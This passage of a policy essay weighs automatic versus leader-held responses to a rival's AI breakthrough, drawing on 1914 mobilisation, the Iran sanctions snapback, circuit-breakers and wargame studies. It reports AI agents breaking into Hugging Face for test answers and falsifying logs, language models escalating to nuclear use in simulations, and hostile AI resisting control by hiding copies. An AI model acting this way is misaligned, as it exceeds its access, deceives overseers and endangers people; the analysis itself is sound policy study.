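A trigger that responds to a rival's AI breakthrough would add to *p* without raising *a*, because it would not punish the rival for attacking. The rival could avoid a correct response by staying behind the red line, but it could not prevent a mistaken one. Mazarr objects to MAIM on similar grounds, arguing that it would make the threat to attack first a permanent feature of the rivalry.

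### The mobilisations of 1914

The usual historical warning about linked responses is the start of the First World War. Europe's armies depended on reservists, who had to travel to the frontiers by train on detailed timetables. France and Russia had agreed in the 1890s that if Germany or one of its allies mobilised, both would mobilise all their forces at once, without needing to consult each other. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia was ready, and then turn east. Each day that Russia spent preparing left Germany less time to do this.

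Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, and Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany demanded that Russia stop, and on 1 August it declared war on Russia and mobilised. France mobilised the same day. Most armies could mobilise and wait behind their frontiers, but the German plan included an attack on Liège, in Belgium, within days. German mobilisation therefore meant war in practice, and the invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the war on 4 August.

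Historians disagree about how automatic this was. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that the plans had trapped statesmen who were only bluffing. Marc Trachtenberg replied in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that the leaders understood that mobilisation would probably lead to war and mobilised anyway. Fritz Fischer had gone further in the 1960s, arguing that Germany's leaders had deliberately risked a general war, in which case the timetables would explain little about why war came.

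Two episodes suggest that leaders could still interrupt the process. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, and ordered it again the next day. His chief of staff reportedly promised to smash his own telephone so that nobody could call to cancel it again. France did not mobilise when Austria-Hungary first called up troops against Serbia, though its agreement with Russia seems to have required it.

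On 1 August 1914 the German emperor hoped that Britain might keep France out of the war, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east instead of west. Moltke answered that this was impossible. The year before, his staff had stopped updating the plan for a large eastern deployment. The general who had run the army's railway section later published a book to show that the railways could have managed the move.

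A ruler or cabinet approved every major order, so none of these plans was an automatic trigger as defined here. Trachtenberg has the better argument on that point. But the plans left leaders with fewer options and less time. When the emperor wanted a different war plan, he found that his generals had prepared only one.

Karl Mueller of RAND considers the evidence strong that wars do not start by accident (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). That is reassuring about arrangements that leave the decision to a leader, because the evidence comes from wars that leaders ordered. It is much less reassuring about automatic triggers, which would not have given the tsar an evening to reconsider.

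AI plans could become linked in a similar way. The United States might have orders to sabotage any Chinese laboratory that began an intelligence recursion, while China had orders to answer any intrusion by moving its laboratories underground. Each order might look sensible to the officials who wrote it. But if American planners treated hardened data centres as a second red line, as some writers on MAIM suggest, an American intrusion based on a false alarm would lead China to cross that line.

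### What changes when the target is an AI project?

The fear of surprise attack was so strong in the nuclear case because the side that struck first might destroy the weapons aimed at it. An attack on a data centre would leave the rival's hackers, missiles and nuclear warheads intact, because they would be somewhere else, and the rival could use them to hit back. Sabotage would therefore protect a state from the rival's future AI but barely reduce the rival's present ability to sabotage it in return.

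Like Delaney, James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, doubts that advanced AI would remove a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A disarming attack would need an enormous number of things to go right the first time, and nobody could test it realistically beforehand. The defender could also use decoys, choose its actions at random, or find ways to deliver warheads without missiles. If Fearon is right, attacking a nuclear-armed state's AI project will remain very risky, which raises *a*.

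Mazarr mentions an important exception, that a state might be able to prevent an attack if it reached superintelligence first. In that case, its rival would have a strong reason to strike early, and the leading state would have a strong reason to hurry.

Exposed data centres could make this better or worse, depending on whether they are more like unprotected missiles or submarines. Ellsberg warned against putting unprotected American missiles in Europe. He thought they would lower both sides' critical risk, because they would be useful in an American first strike but easy for the Soviet Union to destroy by striking first. Submarines, which are hard to find, would raise the Soviet critical risk, because the United States could still retaliate after an attack.

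Cities were also exposed in the Cold War, but their exposure helped deter both sides, because neither could start a war without endangering its own. A data centre that mainly serves an economy is more like a city, since its exposure gives its owner a reason for restraint. One that is about to produce decisive military power is more like an unprotected missile, which invites a first strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want AI projects to stay vulnerable to reassure rivals, but their own argument about superintelligence suggests that a leading project is more like the missile.

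A state can also rebuild a damaged project, so an attack on one does less damage than the loss of a city would. Mueller recommends spreading facilities out and preparing to reconstitute them, because an attack that achieves little is less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller's (2026) *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* proposes making the whole American AI sector more resilient to deter conflict. But the ability to rebuild does little to reassure a state that expects its rival to win before the rebuilding is finished.

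These considerations change the numbers in the example considerably. The figures below are again invented, and the last column assumes the same 32% fear of attack:

| Change to the example | *a* | *b* | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 30% | Strike |
| The rival might retaliate with nuclear weapons | 60 | 100 | 60% | Wait |
| A damaged project could recover quickly | 30 | 60 | 50% | Wait |
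| Sabotage looks cheap and deniable | 10 | 100 | 10% | Strike |
| Being hit would mean losing the race for good | 30 | 300 | 10% | Strike |

Two rivals are therefore more likely to hold back from kinetic attacks than from covert sabotage, where the penalty for acting seems low. Mueller notes that making an attack likely to fail does little to discourage it if the attacker loses almost nothing by trying. He also warns that a small conflict can grow into a large one, so the mildest responses are not necessarily the safest to automate.

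The last row depends on what leaders believe. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell the military potential of its AI, since a frightened rival may act on the claims. He admits that governments have much less influence over such claims than AI companies do.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the simplest game, economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes made the rivalry less stable. Cooperation became possible when the game included dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI or its spread to other groups. These results follow from the payoffs Root chose, and nobody has measured the real ones. Changing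 a single value is enough to reverse the decision in the table above.

### A hair trigger, or the race itself?

Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Mueller made the best-known version of this objection to MAIM in a March 2025 essay. They argued that each side would find it very hard to tell when the other's AI had become dangerous, so both would watch with near-paranoid intensity and often misread what they saw. As Mazarr quotes the essay, "The result could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

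Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they did to Arnold, that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think escalation between rational states is unavoidable without cooperative measures, and that MAIM's talks and inspections would provide some of them.

Each side is partly right about the example. The race could explain why each government puts the chance of deliberate attack at 20%, and no change in MAIM would remove that fear completely. But the extra 15% comes from the triggers. Talks and inspections might also lower the 20% estimate. If they cut it to 10%, the combined chance of attack would be 23.5% even with the triggers, and both governments would wait.

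The reply defends MAIM fairly well because a leader would still decide at every rung of its escalation ladder, but it would be a weak defence of a government that automated its response.

The reply is weaker still if the fear of deliberate attack is exaggerated. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders may have no interest in attacking American AI projects and might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research, then copy the results and put them to use faster. If the chance of a deliberate attack were only 5%, the triggers in the example would raise the total risk to about 19%, and most of that would come from the precautions.

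Kreps and colleagues also disagree among themselves about the race. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows how advanced the other is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. A shorter race would at least leave less time for a false trigger. If the risk of one is 3% a month, the total risk is about 14% over five months and 31% over a year. But a state that is racing has little reason to be open, and without openness the speed would not help much.

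States could instead commit to restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war is especially likely if a state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. A government also could not sincerely make this promise while keeping a trigger set to attack after a rival's breakthrough.

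More reliable information might reduce the danger more than promises would. Schelling argued that a state can benefit from improving its enemy's warning system at its own expense, because an enemy who does not expect a surprise has less reason to strike. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By the same reasoning, the American government might gain by helping China confirm that no American laboratory had begun a recursion, although it would have to reveal some secrets.

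### A third state with little to lose

Most of this analysis assumes two rivals with comparable AI projects. Abecassis's MIRI study of MAIM explicitly excludes cases in which a third party does the deterring. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia as a state with a weak AI programme, and suggest that such a state might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

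A state in this position has few data centres, so it has little to fear from a response in kind. Even a state with a moderate AI programme may like the exchange, which Mueller compares to a chess player giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. The threat of matching sabotage might restrain the United States and China, but it would hardly restrain Russia. Restraining Russia would require a threat to something else it valued, and that means a wider conflict.

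A weak state also has two possible winners to fear. If its leaders saw a 20% chance that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and an independent 20% chance that China would, they would face a 36% chance that at least one would. They would have to stop both projects to be safe. If sabotage worked four times out of five, they would stop both only 64% of the time, and the victims could rebuild.

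Fearon's argument gives Russian leaders some reason to wait. A nuclear-armed state without advanced AI can still destroy some of an attacker's cities, so it remains dangerous to invade and can resist threats to its most important interests. A weak state without nuclear weapons would have less reason for confidence, but also much less ability to attack a superpower's data centres.

The larger problem for two rivals with automatic triggers might be that they blame each other for what a third state does. If Russia secretly sabotaged an American laboratory during a crisis over Taiwan, American systems might attribute the attack to China and respond. In the example, two governments whose combined fear of attack was 23.5% would both wait. Adding a separate 10% chance that a third state's sabotage would set off the other side's trigger would raise the total to about 31%, and both would strike.

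Mueller thinks better tools for identifying attackers are clearly desirable because they don't make any other state less secure. But investigators can take weeks or months to identify the source of a cyberattack, and an automatic trigger would already have fired by then.

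## Can a state keep the speed without making the response automatic?

In the hypothetical timeline of a rival's breakthrough, analysts detected the change on day 30 and finished assessing it on day 44. The leader then took ten days to choose and authorise a response. Delegation removed those ten days, but a leader who kept the decision could save nearly as much time by starting to deliberate earlier.

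If a standing rule brought the president and senior advisers together within a day of detection, even while analysts were still unsure, they could use the two weeks of assessment to work out what they would do if the report proved true. On day 44 the president would need perhaps one more day to read the final assessment and decide. Officers would then act on day 47, compared with day 46 under delegated authority and day 56 with no advance arrangement.

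The president has to keep that last day free for a real decision. If he promises in advance to attack as soon as the analysts agree, he has built an automatic trigger.

### Five ways to save time or limit the damage

| Design | Step it shortens | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger that starts consultation | Decision, which overlaps with assessment | Leaders stop taking the meetings seriously |
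| Prepared options and exercises | Decision and execution | The plan fits a different crisis, or a rival mistakes a rehearsal for an attack |
| Delegated authority for reversible steps only | Authorisation of mild responses | The step achieves too little, or the rival cannot tell that it is reversible |
| Two-person approval | None, since it slows delegated action slightly | Both people rely on the same report |
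| Expiry date | None, but it limits how long a bad order lasts | Leaders renew the order out of habit, or hurry to use it |

The United States consulted in this way about missile warnings during the Cold War. A suspicious signal started a telephone conference among duty officers, and a more worrying one brought in their superiors. Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart reported in 1980 that in 18 months the system had produced 147 warnings serious enough for officers to consider whether an attack was under way. None led to a launch. Consultation triggers can therefore tolerate many false alarms, as long as busy officials keep attending. An agency that checked a dozen laboratories every month, with a 5% chance of a false warning per check, would convene the president's advisers unnecessarily about seven times a year, and they would probably soon send their deputies instead.

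Planning and rehearsal shorten the decision because officials already know the options, the legal objections and who must take part. But exercises carry risks too. On 9 November 1979, training software that simulated a Soviet missile attack got onto the live American warning system. Fighters took off before officers had checked the satellite and radar data, which showed no attack. In November 1983 NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how much Soviet leaders feared a real attack.

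Reversible steps could give the president time to deliberate. For example, an officer with standing authority could disrupt a rival's computing for ten days while the president decided what to do next. But the rival's engineers would find an intruder in their network and could not know that the damage was temporary. The disruption might also expose the access that spies were using to check the warning. Steps at home, such as isolating American data centres or suspending exports of AI chips, avoid these problems and are much better candidates for delegation, though they would do little to slow recursive self-improvement already under way.

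Two-person approval works best if the two people belong to different organisations and have different reasons to hesitate. Before acting against a rival's AI project, the cyber commander might need the agreement of a senior intelligence official who had seen the raw evidence. The second approval would add little protection if that official had also written the warning.

Expiry dates are easy to write, but renewal makes them easy to defeat. The national emergency over Iran that President Carter declared in November 1979 lapses each year unless the president extends it, and every president since has extended it. An expiry date can also hurry people into acting, as it did with the UN sanctions on Iran.

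### How UN sanctions on Iran returned without a vote to impose them

In July 2015 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed a deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. American negotiators worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The resolution solved this by reversing the default:

1. Any state that took part in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its side.
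2. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted.
3. If it passed nothing, the old sanctions applied again.

A veto could normally protect Iran from sanctions, but under this procedure a veto by Britain, France or the United States would bring them back. A government had to choose to send the notice, and after that the response was automatic.

Britain, France and Germany sent the notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a week later a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month delay also won only four votes. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

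The mechanism was fast and credible, and it left a month for diplomacy, although the diplomacy failed. Three problems would carry over to AI.

The parties disputed who could start the process. The United States tried in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but nearly every other Council member said it no longer had the right. In 2025 Russia and China called the European notice invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions, so although the response was formally automatic, it was only partial.

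The option was also due to expire on 18 October 2025. The Europeans had to send their notice by mid-September to use it, and Russia was to chair the Council in October, so they had reason to act in August. They might have waited longer for an agreement if the option had expired later.

Finally, the sanctions did not settle the dispute. Iran stopped honouring an inspections agreement it had signed during the 30 days, and five months after the sanctions returned, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The sanctions clearly did not remove the perceived need for force, though the attack does not show that they made war more likely.

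Governments could copy the procedure for AI with a group that supplied chips and cloud computing. If one member reported a forbidden training run, supplies would stop after a week or two unless the group voted to continue them. A mistake would cost money but could be corrected, so this is a far safer use of an automatic trigger than sabotage. But the threat would be weak against China. According to Reuters, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. In November 2026 Washington also tightened its limits on advanced chips and on renting them abroad, which left it with less to cut off.

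### Relying on resilience instead of threats

These designs all assume that a rival's breakthrough demands a quick response. Frelinger and Mueller want to make speed less necessary. Their AGI Rideout strategy, published by RAND in April 2026, adapts the nuclear planning idea of riding out an attack, which means absorbing it and then deciding how to reply. The United States would make its AI sector harder to cripple and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller say the aim is to avoid strategic disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes and to keep as many options open as possible for later leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it.

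Better defences would reduce the harm from a poor warning, even if intelligence did not improve, because a leader would need more confidence before acting. If missing a breakthrough is three times as bad as sabotaging a rival on a false alarm, a leader should act once the warning is more than 25% likely to be right. If better defences made the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold would rise to 50%, and a warning that was 27% likely to be right would no longer justify sabotage.

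Frelinger and Mueller's colleague Mazarr proposes a related strategy that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It combines promises not to attack each other's AI programmes, better intelligence, and continued investment to avoid falling far behind. Its most important element is resilience, which includes dispersing, hardening and even hiding parts of the AI infrastructure, and preparing society to keep working through disruption. Mazarr thinks the nuclear peace held because each side could retaliate after being hit, and he wants to copy that. He also doubts that quick sabotage could work on the scale that MAIM needs, since neither country can strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If he is right, approving such a strike ten days sooner would be pointless.

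Both strategies work only if the rival's lead stays survivable. Mazarr expects gradual progress, which would keep it survivable, though he admits that a single sharp threshold could change leaders' minds. Rideout makes no forecast about AGI's path, but its strategy depends on American countermeasures keeping up with a rival whose weapons are improving quickly. In an intelligence recursion running at ten times the normal pace, a countermeasure that took a year to build would face weapons a decade ahead of those it was designed for. Resilience will seem inadequate to someone who expects that pace, but it looks much more promising for the more gradual progress that METR measured at Anthropic.

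Resilience could also frighten the rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a fortified data centre could be a sign of a bid for dominance, so if both American ideas circulated in Beijing, China might think Rideout crossed a red line. Mazarr's plan contains a similar problem, because he wants the United States to be transparent about its posture but also to conceal parts of its AI infrastructure. A government could ease the tension by first protecting power, water and hospitals, which threatens nobody. Even then, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that resilience is a poor excuse for neglecting risks that governments could have prevented earlier.

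### The US-China incident channel

A leader who has kept the decision to respond can also ask the rival what is going on. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel that might allow this. *Urgent* (2026), the first report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says the channel is for "AI-related incidents", while the White House called them "SI incidents". Berkowitz noted at the time that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

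In November Bessent said the channel would give prompt notice of serious incidents involving each country's models, according to EconoTimes. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the wider talks may cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber or biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These topics do not include research breakthroughs, and neither government has much reason to report its own.

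Experts interviewed by VOA expect a narrow start. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thinks the most likely reason for a notice is an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Most of the agent breaches of 2026 would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Triolo adds that each government first needs a law or rule requiring its companies to report incidents, because officials cannot pass on information they don't have.

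The channel came out of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue under the two countries' economic consultation mechanism, and had already held a first session. Both are senior leaders and they know each other, but neither commands cyber forces or runs an intelligence service, so in a crisis their staff would have to get an explanation quickly to the people planning a response.

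Progress during November was mostly verbal. On 13 November, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that Bessent had not said whether the channel was working. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit promised greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when they would apply. By early December neither government had announced that the channel was open.

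The telephone line would do little to stop a mistaken response if it carried only assurances. The warning discussed earlier had a 27% chance of being right. An innocent rival will deny it, but a guilty one probably will too. If a guilty rival would issue a denial nine times out of ten, a denial lowers the chance only to about 25%. Evidence, such as a laboratory's records or a visit, would lower it more. If nine out of ten innocent rivals would provide such evidence but only one in three guilty ones could fake it, the chance drops to about 12%. Nothing published suggests that the line will carry more than assurances.

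A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. And a channel would not help if an automatic trigger fired before the explanation arrived, because no one could then hold back the response.

### Automatic brakes on a state's own AI

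A government can more safely automate a response that affects only its own machines. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes this in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* for some cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. For accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are preset measures that act automatically and reset quickly. He models them on the halts that stop share trading during a crash and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. When an AI deliberately resists control, he wants people to authorise each step of an escalating response and keep the controls in place until they have removed the threat.

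He gives, in effect, three reasons for the split. First, an accident usually ends once something breaks the connection between the systems causing it, whereas a hostile AI would adapt to its opponents' actions. Second, a hostile AI might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices and start again after a quick reset. Third, circuit-breakers are politically easy to adopt, while the harsher measures need the kind of approval that national security decisions require.

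The measures grow with the severity of the incident:

| Severity | Automatic, for accidents | Deliberate, for a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Kill switches, isolated test environments, checkpoints where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| Middle | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks, emergency limits on computing | Shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power, a coordinated international response |
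| Highest | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting links between national infrastructures | Turning off power and production, even at catastrophic cost |

The main weakness of Gruetzemacher's framework is that it leaves out detection and verification. A circuit-breaker depends on identifying which column applies, which people struggled to do in 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were looking for test answers, which sounds like an accident, but VOA cites a Reuters report that they also falsified logs to hide what they were doing. An automatic halt should probably fire in either case, with people deciding afterwards whether it is safe to restart.

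Circuit-breakers can also make people behave worse. China introduced one for its stock market on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The circuit-breaker closed the market that afternoon, and again on 7 January within half an hour of opening, because traders rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. Regulators suspended the system the next day. An AI company that knew a spike in computing would halt its models might likewise hide the spike, or rush to finish a risky run before reaching the limit.

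The lowest row of the table affects only the developer. A company whose kill switch fires by mistake loses some work but can switch its models back on. The middle row could be visible abroad, and a country that suddenly divided its networks during a crisis might look as if it were preparing for a cyberattack. Giving notice of such a shutdown would be a sensible use of the US-China incident channel, and easier to agree on than giving notice of embarrassing accidents. The highest row requires governments to cooperate in a way they have not yet begun to discuss in public.

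### Should software make the decision?

Software could remove the leader's ten days, and AI could in principle weigh more evidence than the advisers. Governments have so far said they will keep AI out of the most serious decisions. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement included no means of checking compliance, and it covered only nuclear use, so it would not apply to sabotage of a laboratory or a conventional missile strike on one.

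In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reached a wider but looser understanding that people must be involved in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments still have to settle which operations are major and how much a person must do. An officer who approved a machine's recommendation within five seconds might satisfy the understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

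Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave when they make the decisions in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Each of five models ran eight fictional countries for two simulated weeks, choosing from actions that ranged from talks to nuclear strikes. All five escalated at times, even when the game began without a conflict.

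*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared AI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts' but could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices, so a government might struggle to make such software cautious by telling it to imitate cautious people.

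In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which could differ. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end and lost them, but it escalated sharply when it knew there was a deadline.

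The result about deadlines is the most relevant to a rival's AI breakthrough, since the reason to automate the response is that time is running out. But these were games in which no real deaths were at stake and the rules rewarded winning, and 21 games are too few to measure precisely how any model tends to behave. People in war games also use nuclear weapons more readily than real leaders have. The experiments cannot predict what an AI would do with real authority, but they give no reason to expect it to be calmer than a president.

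The case for using software is stronger for the earlier steps, which take 44 of the 56 days in the example. If AI tools halved the time needed for assessment, they would save a week, which is most of what delegation would save, and the leader would still make the decision. Hugging Face's staff used AI in a similar way after the attack in July. The *Converging Risks* report recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people use the software before governments rely on it for military decisions. Assessing a rival's AI would require all three, because an officer who could not trace the software's reasoning would have little basis for overruling it.
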